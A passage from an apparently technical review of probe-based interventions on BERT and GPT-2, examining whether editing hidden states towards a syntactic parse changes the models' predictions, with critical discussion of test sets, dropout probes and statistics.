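The parse also leaves most of the state undetermined. The example has ten words, so the edit can adjust 10,240 numbers, but the parse specifies only 45 distances. Many sets of states would satisfy the probe, and the probe's weights determine which one gradient descent reaches.

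### Four sets of ambiguous sentences

Each test sentence has two parses that call for different outputs. Tucker and colleagues used two sets of these sentences for the masked-word model and two for the question-answering model, which answered by marking a stretch of a given text.

| Test set | Example | Sentences | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | 243 | Share of probability on words that fit joined nouns |
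| NP/Z | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | 60 | Share of probability on adverbs |
| Relative clause | The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge. Who was desperate? | 192 | Probability that the answer starts in "the smart women" |
| NP/VP | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | 144 | Probability that the answer starts in "the girl" |

In the NP/Z set, the verb "scratched" can take a noun phrase (NP) as its object or no object (Z, for zero). If the dog scratched the vet, the main clause "___ ran" still needs a subject, such as "she". If the dog just scratched, "the vet" is the subject of "ran", and an adverb such as "immediately" fits the blank. Psychologists use sentences like these to study how readers recover from a wrong first parse. Tucker and colleagues took 24 of their 60 sentences from a 2004 study by Whitney Tabor and Sean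 Hutchins and generated the other 36 from a template.

In the relative-clause set, "who were desperate" can describe both groups or only the rich men. The NP/VP sentences have the same ambiguity as the telescope example, where a modifier can attach to either a noun phrase or a verb phrase.

BERT gives a probability to each of more than 30,000 words, but the researchers looked only at a short list for each masked-word set and rescaled the probabilities on it to add up to 1. For coordination, the list was "was", "is", "were", "are" and "as". *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) counted "as" with "were" and "are", presumably because "saw the boy and the dog as falling" also joins the nouns. For NP/Z, the list had 18 words, taken from the model's most likely predictions with and without edits.

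Rescaling hides any drop in the total probability of the five coordination words. Suppose an edit cuts that total from 90% to 9% and raises the plural words' share of it from half to two thirds. The measure would show a clear success, although the model had almost stopped predicting a suitable word. The question-answering measure does not have this problem, because Tucker and colleagues did not rescale it. The question-answering model rarely gave more than 1% probability to answers starting outside the two noun phrases.

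### The masked-word model follows the parse

The three-layer distance probe gave the clearest results. At each layer, the researchers tested whether an edit towards one parse raised the probability of the words that fit it. They compared the result first with the unedited model and then with an edit towards the other parse. The table lists the layers where they report a significant effect (p < 0.01).

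| Comparison | Coordination | NP/Z | Significant on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit towards joined nouns, or towards the adverb parse, against no edit | 6 to 14, among others | 4 to 13 | 6 to 13 |
| The same edit against an edit towards the other parse | 4 to 21 | 5 to 19 | 5 to 19 |

Comparing the two edits with each other is more informative than comparing either with no edit. Both start from the same states, use the same probe and run to convergence, so general damage should affect them similarly. If they differ in the predicted direction, the cause must be the difference between the two parses or something correlated with it. In the coordination set, edits with distance probes also made plural words more likely under the plural parse and singular words more likely under the singular parse.

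The comparison is still not a perfect control, because the two edits may differ in size. For "as the author wrote the book ___ grew", the unedited model predicted "it" or "they", which fit the parse where the author wrote the book. Its states were probably already closer to that parse, so the edit towards the adverb parse had to change them more. If any large change to the states made pronouns less probable, adverbs could become more probable for reasons unrelated to the parse. A random edit of the same size would have tested this, but Tucker and colleagues report none.

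They looked at this sentence more closely with an edit at layer 5. Editing towards the adverb parse raised the probability of words such as "suddenly", and editing towards the noun parse raised that of words such as "it" and "they". When they rebuilt the trees from the edited states, each tree matched the target parse. This confirms that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence about the state as a whole, because gradient descent had adjusted the states for thousands of steps to make the probe produce those trees.

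### Linear and multi-layer probes

Edits with the multi-layer distance probes changed the masked-word model's predictions more effectively than edits with the linear probe. The multi-layer probes also recovered the parse more accurately, as expected of more powerful classifiers. Hewitt and Manning had kept their probes linear to test a strict hypothesis about how BERT stores trees, and to avoid a probe that learns to parse. Others had argued that a more powerful probe is always preferable because it captures more of the information in the hidden state.

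Tucker and colleagues judge probes by how clearly their edits shift the output in the way grammar predicts. The three-layer probe did better than the linear one on this test, so they suggest that the usual advice to prefer simple probes "may be misleading".

The test works well for finding probes that rely on features the rest of the model ignores, but less well for finding probes that rely on too many of the features the model uses. A powerful probe can learn to use anything that tends to accompany a parse, such as the number of the verb, and an edit that also changes those features would affect the output more. A larger effect therefore does not always mean that the probe has found the model's own representation of the parse.

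### Why the depth edits may have failed

The depth probe did not produce consistent changes in either masked-word set. Tucker and colleagues conclude that the model seems to use a representation of syntax based on distance. Another possible explanation, which they do not discuss, is that the two parses of each test sentence hardly differ in depth.

The published trees for "as the author wrote the book ___ grew" make this easy to check. In both trees, the blank and "wrote" attach to the root, "grew". The trees differ only in where "book" attaches, which is to "grew" in the adverb parse and to "wrote" in the noun parse. As a result, "book" and its article each move by one level, while the other six words keep their depth. The distances change for 12 of the 28 pairs of words.

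The blank has depth 1 in both parses. A depth probe reads each word separately, so the edits towards the two parses push the blank's own state in the same direction and can differ there only in when they stop. Any further difference in the prediction has to reach the blank through attention, from the changed states of "the" and "book". The distance edits, by contrast, push the blank's state in different directions from the first steps, because the target distance between "book" and the blank is two edges in the adverb parse and three in the noun parse.

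In the coordination sentences, too, the blank has the same depth in both parses (1, under the convention used above), while "boy" and "dog" each move down one level. BERT may still use depth, but a fair test would need sentences in which the blank's depth depends on the parse.

### The question-answering model barely responds

Tucker and colleagues ran the same edits on a BERT model trained further on SQuAD, a large set of questions about short texts. The probes also predicted parses accurately from this model's hidden states, so the syntactic information had survived the extra training. If the model used that information, an edit that attached "who were desperate" only to "rich men" should have made it less likely to start its answer at "the smart women".

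This did not happen reliably. With the three-layer distance probe, the choice of layer affected the answer more than the choice of parse did, and the other probes did no better. In the graphs for the relative-clause set, the probability that the answer starts in the first noun phrase stays at roughly 0.83 to 0.92, whatever the probe, layer or parse. This left plenty of room for the edit towards "only the rich men" to lower it. No probe had a consistent effect on the NP/VP sentences either, including those about the telescope.

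When the effect of the edits depends more on the layer than on the parse, the edits are probably disturbing the model in a general way. Some of this disturbance probably occurs in the masked-word model too, which is another reason to compare its two edits with each other.

Tucker and colleagues rebuilt the trees here too and found that the edits had produced the intended parses. Their results suggest, but "admittedly cannot definitely prove", that the model had not learned to use the syntactic information that the probes detect. They point to earlier evidence that training for a specific task makes a model's representations less like those of humans.

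This caution was right. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues found effects in a question-answering BERT with probes trained to read redundant copies of the information. The 2021 design also gives two reasons for doubt. First, the researchers changed the model and the sentences at the same time. They tested the choice between "was" and "were" only in the masked-word model, and the question of who was desperate only in the question-answering model. The weak effects could therefore come from the extra training, or from relative clauses and prepositional phrases being harder to edit than coordination.

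Second, the answer depends on the question as well as the sentence. Below the edited layer, attention has already moved information from the original sentence into the question's vectors. The chosen parse covers only the sentence, so an edit may leave the question's vectors unchanged, with information from the old parse still in them. The masked-word tests avoid this problem because the blank is part of the edited sentence.

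### How much the sentences add up to

The masked-word result is the stronger of the two, but it also depends on how Tucker and colleagues built their sentences. They measured significance with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in output by size and checks whether those in the predicted direction outweigh the rest. The test assumes independent samples, but the sentences they built are not independent of each other.

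The coordination set fills five slots in one template with three words each, giving $3^5 = 243$ sentences, so every noun, verb and adjective appears in 81 of them. "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ tall" and "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ orange" differ by one word, and we expect BERT to treat them similarly. The question-answering sets have the same weakness. The 144 NP/VP sentences, for example, combine 16 pairs of people and animals with nine pairs of a verb and an object, such as "saw" and "telescope".

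The test is easy to pass. If seven independent sentences all shift in the predicted direction, the probability of this by chance is $1/2^7$, or about 0.008, which is already below the threshold of 0.01. If 243 near copies all shift by a tiny amount, the calculated probability is close to zero, although they may provide little more information than a handful of sentences would. The layers are not independent tests either, because each layer's states are built from those of the layer below. A long run of significant layers shows that the effect is stable in these sentences, but not how far it extends to others.

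The NP/Z set is better in this respect. Tucker and colleagues plotted the 24 sentences from the psychological study separately from the 36 they generated, and the results were similar. The effect was in the predicted direction in both batches, and in a second construction with a different kind of answer, which is better evidence than a low p-value from one template.

### Does the edit carry number with it?

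A more serious objection is that the coordination edit may change information about grammatical number. In English, two singular nouns joined by "and" usually take a plural verb. When joined nouns are the subject in the probe's training parses, the verb's hidden state therefore probably contains information that the verb is plural. A probe could learn to use that information to predict the distance between the nouns.

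An edit towards joined nouns might then make the blank's state itself more plural. BERT would predict "were" because that state now resembles a plural verb's, without using the new tree. The experiment would have repeated the 2018 edit of grammatical number, only less directly. A rise in the probability of "as", which has no number, would be some evidence against this objection, but the published measure adds it to the probabilities of "were" and "are", so it can't settle the matter.

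Sentences that need the same verb number under both parses would directly test whether an edit changes number as well as the parse. In "The woman saw the boys and the dogs ___ falling", both parses require a plural verb, so an edit towards joined clauses should leave "were" well ahead of "was". If it makes "was" more likely, the edit is also changing number. In "The woman saw the boy or the dog ___ falling", both parses normally take a singular verb, so an edit towards joined nouns should leave "was" ahead. Tucker and colleagues report neither test.

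The NP/Z set partly addresses this. The masked word there can be an adverb or a noun or pronoun, and number does not determine which. "It" and "they" differ in number but fit the same parse, while "suddenly" has no number. There is no obvious reason an accidental change from singular to plural would move probability from both pronouns to adverbs. Number therefore can't explain both masked-word results, though it may account for some of the effect in the coordination set.

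The published NP/Z trees strengthen this answer. They contain no part-of-speech labels, and the blank is attached to "grew" whether it holds an adverb or a subject. The edit towards the adverb parse moves the hidden states towards a tree in which "book" is attached to "grew". If the later layers use this attachment, "grew" already has its subject, and an adverb is the natural choice for the blank. We would expect a model that uses syntax to go from structure to word choice in this way.

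But a similar objection applies to word class. When one word stands between a subject and its verb in ordinary text, it is often an adverb, as in "the book suddenly grew". The probe could learn that a word two edges from the preceding noun tends to be an adverb, so an edit could make the blank's state more adverb-like. In earlier deletion experiments, BERT's word predictions depended heavily on part-of-speech information, so even a small accidental shift toward adverbs might change its prediction.

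## 2022: redundant encoding and probes trained with dropout

The 2021 edits changed the parse that a probe read from the question-answering BERT but barely changed the model's answers. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues argued that such a result can be a false negative. BERT may hold the same syntactic information in several places, so an edit can change the copy the probe reads and miss the copy the later layers use. They trained new probes to read every copy, and edits through these probes did change the model's answers. Such edits still had no effect on two other BERT models, which were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

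### How an edit can miss

The smallest example of redundant encoding is a state of two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, that are always equal. For "the girl saw the boy with the telescope", let both be −1 when "with the telescope" attaches to "saw" and 1 when it attaches to "the boy". The model uses only $z_1$ to decide who had the telescope, answering "the girl" if it is negative and "the boy" if it is positive. A probe can predict the attachment equally well from either number, so suppose it learns $p = z_2$.

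We start from $(-1,-1)$ and edit towards "the boy" by gradient descent on the loss $(z_2-1)^2$. The gradient is $(0,\ 2(z_2-1))$, which is $(0,-4)$ at the start. Its first component is always zero, so $z_1$ stays at $-1$ and the edit ends at $(-1,1)$. The probe now attaches the telescope to the boy, but the model still answers "the girl". We would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the parse, when in fact its answer depends only on the parse.

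If the probe instead averages the two numbers, $p = (z_1+z_2)/2$, the two components of its gradient are equal. Both numbers therefore rise together to $(1,1)$, and the answer flips.

Tucker and colleagues reason that if a probe uses all the syntactic information in a state, an edit will change whatever part the model uses. The probe's weights also have to be reasonably even. With $p = 0.2z_1 + 0.8z_2$, the edit ends at about $(-0.41,\ 1.35)$, and the answer is still "the girl". In this example, $z_1$ needs about 29% of the total weight for the answer to flip.

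A model can also read both copies. Suppose it answers "the girl" whenever either number is negative. If both are negative, making one positive doesn't change the answer, although both help to cause it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that experiments on neural networks systematically miss causes of this kind. It also argues that such causes are very common in neural networks because a layer contains many units, some of which are likely to have similar effects.

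### Measuring the overlap

To test for redundancy in BERT, Tucker and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a word's depth in the parse tree, $D$, and its hidden state at layer 4, $Z$, which has 768 numbers. They also estimated it between $D$ and each half of that state, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They reported it in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

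The whole state held far less information about depth than its two halves added together, so the halves held some of the same information.

| Model | First half | Second half | Whole state | Sum of halves minus whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Question-answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The chain rule for information explains the last column:

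$$I(Z;D) = I(Z_1;D) + I(Z_2;D \mid Z_1).$$

The final term is the information the second half adds once the first is known. In the masked-word model it is only $2.7-2.2=0.5$ nats, although the second half provides 2.6 nats by itself. The first half already provides the other 2.1 nats.

These figures are estimates from a method called MINE, which trains a neural network $T$ to tell real pairs of state and depth from random pairs. The network's training maximises

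$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[e^{T}].$$

With exact averages, this number can't exceed the true mutual information, so MINE gives a lower bound. (The paper's appendix omits the logarithm from the formula.) Three lower bounds can't by themselves prove that the halves overlap. If the whole state held 4.8 nats, for example, the masked-word model's two halves might share nothing.

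We can rule that case out, because a state can't hold more information about depth than there is uncertainty in depth. With $n$ possible depths, that uncertainty is at most $\ln n$, so 4.8 nats would require at least 122 different depths, which no ordinary sentence's tree has. So if the estimates for the halves are true lower bounds, the information in the two halves does overlap.

But given the same ceiling, the estimates are probably too high. To provide 2.8 nats, depth would need at least 17 values, all about equally common. Most words in a newspaper sentence are within about ten levels of the root, which puts the ceiling nearer to $\ln 10 = 2.3$. The estimates may be too high because the network overfitted the 5,000 sentences it was trained on. Tucker and colleagues don't mention checking it on new sentences.

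Estimators of this type have known faults. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that under some conditions MINE's variance can grow exponentially with the true information. They also found that existing estimators fail a basic test that information from independent sources should add up. This matters here because the evidence for redundancy is that two amounts fail to add up. *MIST* (2025) describes a newer estimator that still gives inconsistent results on that test. In the BERT experiment, the standard deviation over five trials was below 0.2 nats, so random variation can't explain gaps of more than 2 nats, though a consistent bias could explain part of them.

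Even a perfect estimate would not show what information the halves share. Some words have typical depths. For example, "the" normally hangs below a noun, and a main verb is often at the root. Both halves of a state probably identify the word, and this alone would make their information about depth overlap. A comparison with states that identify the word but not its context would have helped, but Tucker and colleagues report none. A false negative also requires the probe and the later layers to rely on different copies, and only the edits can test whether they do.

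### Masking the probe's input

Tucker and colleagues considered training many probes, each on a different part of the state, so that together they would have to use all the informative parts. They approximated this with one probe and a dropout layer, which sets a random selection of the probe's inputs to zero. The selection changes with every training batch, so the probe can't rely on any single copy of the information.

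The two-number example shows why this spreads the weights. Let both inputs equal the correct label $x$, which is −1 or 1, and let the probe predict $az_1+bz_2$. Without dropout, its squared error is $(a+b-1)^2$. This is zero for $(0,1)$, for $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and for any other pair that adds up to 1, so training can stop at any of them. Dropout masks each input with probability $\alpha$, and the standard version divides the surviving inputs by $1-\alpha$ to keep their average the same. The expected error becomes

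$$(a+b-1)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(a^2+b^2).$$

The new term penalises uneven weights, because $a^2+b^2$ is 1 for $(0,1)$ but $\tfrac12$ for $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The minimum always has $a=b$. At $\alpha=0.4$, both weights are 0.375.

The probes had three layers and a dropout rate between 0 and 0.9, where 0 gives an ordinary probe. The researchers trained each probe from five random starting points. They switched dropout off before editing and stopped each edit when the probe loss reached a chosen value, called the counterfactual loss. A lower counterfactual loss means more gradient steps and a stronger edit.

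Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing. The distance probes ranked word pairs less accurately, and the depth probes found the root less often. Better parsing therefore can't explain why edits made with these probes had larger effects.

### Depth edits in the masked-word model

In 2021, the masked-word model had responded to distance edits but not to depth edits. Tucker and colleagues tested it again on 243 coordination sentences, such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", and on 150 sentences where the blank takes either an adverb or a subject. Without dropout, distance edits again shifted the coordination predictions as grammar requires, and depth edits again had little or no effect. With a dropout rate of 0.4, both kinds of edit had much larger effects, though the effect of depth edits was still smaller.

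The dropout probes succeeded on coordination sentences, so the small difference in depth between the two parses can't fully explain the 2021 failure on these sentences. If the 2022 trees follow the usual conventions, the blank has the same depth in both parses, so the edits must have worked mainly by changing the hidden states of the two nouns, which then affected the blank through attention. Tucker and colleagues conclude that BERT also uses a representation based on depth, but the edits could equally have changed a single representation of the tree that both kinds of probe can read.

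For each experiment, they averaged the gap between the outputs under the two parses over all layers. Stronger edits produced larger gaps, and so did higher dropout at the same counterfactual loss. Both trends are expected if the encoding is redundant, because a stronger edit moves the states further and dropout spreads the movement over more copies of the information.

Dropout may also make the edit larger. In the two-number example, moving from $(-1,-1)$ to $(-1,1)$ covers a distance of 2, while moving to $(1,1)$ covers 2.83, although either edit brings its own probe's loss to zero. Edits with the same counterfactual loss can therefore change the state by different amounts. Tucker and colleagues don't compare edits of equal size, so we can't tell how much of the trend comes from changing more copies rather than from moving further.

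### The question-answering model responds

The researchers used three test sets for the question-answering model. They changed only the hidden states of the ambiguous sentence, not those of the question, and measured the probability that the answer starts in the first of two noun phrases.

| Test set | Example | Prompts | Effect of dropout edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall? | 256 | Largest |
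| Relative clause | I saw the women and the men who were tall. Who was tall? | 192 | Smaller |
| NP/VP | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | 256 | Smaller |

In the coordination example, the speaker either saw that both the men and the women were tall, or saw the men, while the women were tall. An edit towards the parse that joins the nouns should therefore make an answer starting with "the men" more likely. At layer 2, edits using ordinary distance probes shifted the prediction by at most 2% between the two parses, while edits using probes trained with a dropout rate of 0.5 shifted it by roughly 20%. On all three sets, edits using depth probes had a larger effect with any positive dropout rate than without dropout.

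The coordination prompts also help answer an objection to the 2021 masked-word results, that an edit towards joined nouns might only have made the blank more plural. Here the relevant nouns are plural and the verb "were" is already in the sentence, so a change from singular to plural can't explain the shift. The edit may have made "the men" look more like the subject of "were", but a model that used this to answer the question would be using syntax.

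Edits to earlier layers usually had more effect, probably because less of the old parse had reached the question's states by then.

As in 2021, each test set comes from a single template, which limits how far the results extend to other sentences. The five repetitions used different probes but the same language model.

### The inference models do not

In the inference task, a model reads two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Tucker and colleagues trained one BERT model on a standard collection of such pairs and another on the same collection plus HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. The models' test accuracies were 86% and 93%, respectively.

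One prompt paired "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" with "The keys are green". The second sentence follows if "which are green" describes the keys, but not if it describes the cabinets. Both models answered "entailment" to every prompt, whichever parse was inserted. The researchers tried distance probes with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 and edits of several strengths, and no probability changed by more than 1%.

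The first inference model holds about as much information about depth as the others, according to the mutual information estimates. It seems to be a real case of a model not using syntax that a probe can read. If the model relied on shared words, that would explain why it always answered "entailment".

The evidence on the model trained on HANS is weaker. Tucker and colleagues also inserted the correct parse into 486 HANS prompts, such as "The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced." The first model got 50% right by always answering "entailment", and the edits didn't significantly change this. The model trained on HANS already got 99% right, so a correct parse had little room to improve it. Inserting the wrong parse and checking for new errors would have been a better test.

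A model scores each answer and converts the scores into probabilities, so a shift in probability of less than 1% can also correspond to a larger change in the scores. If "entailment" leads its only serious rival by 8 points, its probability is 99.97%, and if an edit cuts the lead to 5, its probability is still 99.3%. If the models were this confident, the scores would have been a more sensitive measure than the probabilities.

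### Inserting the correct parse

Because the question-answering model responded to changes in the parse, Tucker and colleagues tried to improve its answers by giving it the correct parse. They wrote 288 prompts in which verb agreement determines which noun the relative clause describes. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", the answer is the cabinet. If "was" is replaced with "were", the answer is the keys. The researchers built the correct tree for each sentence from the template and used a distance probe to insert it at layer 4.

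The edits raised the F1 score of the model's answers without retraining the model. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. Probes trained with higher dropout typically helped more, but the gain shrank at the highest dropout rates when the edits were strongest.

They had chosen layer 4 using a separate set of validation prompts with different words. The F1 scores at that layer show how the best edit strength depends on dropout.

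| Dropout rate | Loss 0.3 (weakest edit) | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.05 (strongest edit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 75.8 |
| 0.2 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| 0.3 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 71.9 | 67.2 |

The best score with dropout is only 2.4 points above the best score without it. Exact-match scores move in steps of about 1.56 points, which suggests a set of 64 prompts. At layer 4, the best exact-match score was 65.6% with dropout and 62.5% without, which would be 42 prompts against 40. The choice of layer may also have favoured dropout slightly, because ordinary probes reached the same best F1 at layers 1 and 5.

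At a dropout rate of 0.3, the strongest edit scored 8.6 points below the weakest. Tucker and colleagues suspect that strong edits produce off-distribution states, unlike any that the model computes from real text. The two-number example suggests how dropout could cause this. With $\alpha=0.4$ and both weights at 0.375, the probe outputs only 0.75 for the real state $(1,1)$. To make it output exactly 1, the edit has to raise both numbers to 1.33, or to 5.5 at $\alpha=0.9$. A three-layer probe can correct for some of this, but the example fits the observed pattern, in which the combination of high dropout and a low target loss does harm.

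As with the LSTM in 2018, the researchers supplied the information that determines the answer. The improvement is still useful causal evidence, since general damage to the states would rarely make answers better. But even with the correct parse, the model missed the exact answer on at least 22 of the 64 or so validation prompts. Either the edit often failed to change the information that the model used, or something else in the prompt had more influence than the edit.

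Dropout has also helped outside language, though not in every case. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, edited an image classifier using a probe that distinguished animals from vehicles. Supplying the correct category raised accuracy from about 51% to 53% with an ordinary linear probe and to 54% with dropout. In a simulated road junction, they edited the network controlling a car to add information about a vehicle hidden from it, and varying the dropout rate from 0 to 0.8 made no significant difference. The network may have encoded that information only once, or the ordinary probe may have happened to read the copy the network used.

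### How much of the reversal is due to dropout?

The question-answering result went from negative in 2021 to positive in 2022, but Tucker and colleagues had changed more than the probe's dropout layer.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-large, 1,024 numbers per state | BERT-base, 768 numbers per state |
| Probe training | Up to 30 passes through the data | Up to 100 passes |
| End of an edit | No improvement for 5,000 updates | Probe loss reaches a set value |
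| Question-answering test sets | Relative clause, NP/VP | Coordination, relative clause, NP/VP |

Longer training increased the effect even without dropout. In 2022, distance probes trained without dropout had a small effect on the coordination prompts, and this effect shrank when the researchers stopped training after 30 passes, as they had before. The largest effect came from coordination, which Tucker and colleagues had tested only on the masked-word model in 2021. The 2022 effects were weaker on the two constructions that they had tested in both years. This supports the suspicion that the choice of constructions also contributed to the weak effects of 2021.

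The 2022 study's probes with and without dropout can be compared fairly because the model, sentences and training limit were the same. The comparison favors dropout, most clearly at layer 2, where the result rose from 2% to roughly 20%. An ordinary probe can therefore miss an effect that another probe finds in the same states. This doesn't show that the 2021 result for the larger model was a false negative, because neither study used dropout probes on that model. In his 2024 doctoral thesis, *Using Principles from Cognitive Science to Analyze and Guide Language-Related Neural Networks*, Tucker concludes only that some models use representations of syntax and others don't.

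### Reading too much

A probe that has to use everything informative will also use properties that are only correlated with syntax. To see why this is a problem, suppose instead that $z_1$ is the parse, $z_2$ is another property that matches it in 90% of sentences, and the model uses only $z_2$. Editing the parse should then leave the model's output unchanged.

An ordinary probe learns the weights $(1,0)$, because $z_1$ is always right and $z_2$ adds nothing. Its edit moves the state from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,-1)$, and the output correctly stays the same. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the best weights are about $(0.48,\ 0.25)$, because $z_2$ is a good substitute whenever dropout masks $z_1$. The edit now ends at about $(1.84,\ 0.47)$. Because $z_2$ has changed sign, the output flips, and we would wrongly conclude that the model uses the parse. This false positive comes from spreading the weight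 across both coordinates, which prevented a false negative in the earlier example.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as a general trade-off. The more completely an edit changes one property, the more it may damage others, which makes it harder to tell which change affected the output. The paper lists the gradient edits of Tucker and colleagues among the methods with this problem.

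The 2022 results partly address this problem. If dropout edits changed outputs indiscriminately, the inference models' outputs should have changed too, unless those models were too confident for the change to show. The coordination questions also rule out grammatical number, the property most obviously associated with that parse, but not properties such as word order or a noun's typical role. In ordinary text, for example, a noun right after "saw" is usually its object, and dropout encourages a probe to use such regularities when part of its input is missing.

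*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that overlapping and redundant causes complicate these experiments, but argues that every science that infers causes from interventions faces the same difficulty. As a control, it recommends training another probe on the property that might have changed by accident and testing whether that probe can still read the property after the edit. Tucker and colleagues measured the effect of their edits on the parse and the output, but reported no such check on other properties.

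## 2022 to 2024: parse states in GPT-2 and board states in a game model

BERT processes a whole sentence at once, but a GPT model predicts each word from the words before it. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) edited the unfinished parses inside GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL. Edits using one of their three probes shifted next-word predictions in the direction expected from the grammar, but only slightly. In the same year, gradient edits worked far better on a small GPT trained on the board game Othello. A 2023 reanalysis of the Othello model got equally good results with a linear probe and no gradient descent.

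### Why an unfinished sentence needs another probe

"Even though the band left the party" has the same NP/Z ambiguity as the sentences in the BERT experiments. If "the party" is the object of "left", a comma and a main clause such as "the guests stayed" should follow. If it is the subject of the main clause, "went on" can follow. Unlike BERT, GPT-2 has to predict the next word before any later words resolve the ambiguity.

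Eisape and colleagues first tried Hewitt and Manning's distance probe. It recovered trees from GPT-2 almost as well as from BERT models of similar size, which is surprising because GPT-2 can't revise a word's hidden state when later words arrive. In one example, the probe attached "party" to "left" when the input ended at "party". The state of the next word, "went", was closer to the state of "party" than the state of "left" was, so a tree built from the shortest distances now attached "party" to "went", even though the earlier states hadn't changed.

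But a distance probe can't describe the sentence's structure before "went" appears. The tree-building method joins every word to the rest, so it can't leave "the party" unattached until its verb arrives. It also produces only one tree and gives no probabilities for the alternatives.

### A stack and three actions

Eisape and colleagues therefore described a parse by the steps of a parser that builds it. The parser keeps a stack, a list that it changes only at the top. Each item on the stack is a finished piece of the tree, represented by its head word. The parser has three actions:

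- GEN brings in the next word and puts it on top of the stack.
- LEFT-ARC attaches the second item to the top item, which becomes the head.
- RIGHT-ARC attaches the top item to the second item, which becomes the head.

Leaving out "even though", the parser handles the example like this.

| Actions | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|
| GEN "the", GEN "band" | the, band |
| LEFT-ARC | band |
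| GEN "left" | band, left |
| LEFT-ARC | left |
| GEN "the", GEN "party" | left, the, party |
| LEFT-ARC | left, party |

The next action depends on the reading. RIGHT-ARC makes "party" the object of "left", while GEN leaves "party" on the stack, where it can later become the subject of "went".

This doesn't separate the readings perfectly. When the parser attaches a word to a head, that word leaves the top of the stack and can't collect any more dependents. In "even though the band left the party that was raging", "party" is the object of "left", but the parser has to bring in "that was raging" before it attaches "party", so GEN is correct here too. A high probability of GEN can therefore mean that "the party" is a subject, or just that the noun phrase isn't finished. Eisape and colleagues do not discuss this.

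### Three ways to predict the action

Their three probes all give probabilities for the next action, but they make different assumptions about how GPT-2 stores a parse.

The geometric probe uses the distances and depths of a structural probe. If $h_{s_1}$ and $h_{s_2}$ are the hidden states of the top two head words and $\delta_B$ is the distance between them, then

$$P(\text{GEN}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\delta_B(h_{s_1},h_{s_2})-\tau}{\beta}\right).$$

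At the threshold distance $\tau$, this probability is one half. Words further apart are more likely to stay unattached, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the probability changes. The two arc actions share the remaining probability according to depth, with the deeper word as the more likely dependent. (The printed formulas for the arcs favour the deeper word as the head, which contradicts the paper's explanation of them.)

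The multi-layer stack probe feeds the same two hidden states into a small neural network, which learns how to combine them. The third probe, which has no stack, summarises the actions so far with a recurrent network and attends to the hidden states of all the earlier words.

The researchers trained the probes on parser actions from the Penn Treebank. Because computing resources were limited, they trained the third probe only on GPT-2. The multi-layer stack probe parsed better than the geometric one. The probe without a stack predicted actions best, but it attached fewer words correctly when building whole parses. Eisape and colleagues take this to suggest that GPT-2's representation may be stack-based, though not necessarily geometric. I find this inference weak because the stack belongs to the parser, outside GPT-2. It supplies the probe with the two words that matter, which should help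 whatever form GPT-2's representation takes.

### Editing towards an action

To edit the states, the researchers repeatedly took a small step up the gradient of the probe's probability for the parse they wanted:

$$\hat h = h + \epsilon\,\nabla_h P_{\text{probe}}(a\mid h),$$

where $a$ is the sequence of parser actions and $\epsilon$ the step size. Earlier edits descended a loss, but the direction here is the same as for the loss $-\log P$, because $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$. Only the length of the step differs. If the probe gives the desired parse a probability of 0.01, the step is a hundredth as long as a step on the loss would be. The probes used for editing had a dropout rate of 0.4 on their inputs, following the 2022 work on redundancy.

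The team edited one layer at a time, towards each reading in turn, and measured how much this changed the surprisal (negative log-probability) of a continuation.

| Probe | Models edited | Did the continuations shift as predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | GPT-2, GPT-2 XL | No |
| Multi-layer, with a stack | GPT-2, GPT-2 XL | Yes, at several layers of both |
| Attention, no stack | GPT-2 | No |

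The clearest effect was at layer 2 of GPT-2, where continuations like "went on" became more likely by an average of "~8 fold (3 nats)". These two figures don't match, because a change of 3 nats multiplies a probability by $e^3$, or about 20, while a change of 3 bits multiplies it by $2^3 = 8$. It is unclear from the paper which is right. Eisape and colleagues call the effects "small in absolute terms". For example, the edit would raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to only 8 or 20 in 10,000.

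They also tested two continuations that should not distinguish the readings. They expected either edit to make "that was raging" more likely, because it fits both readings, and to leave the probability of a full stop unchanged, because it fits neither. Both results were harder to interpret. The first expectation was probably mistaken, since an edit towards RIGHT-ARC closes the noun phrase and should make "that was raging" less likely. Any change in the probability of a full stop is more troubling, because it would suggest that the edit altered something besides the parse, such as how soon the model predicts the clause will end.

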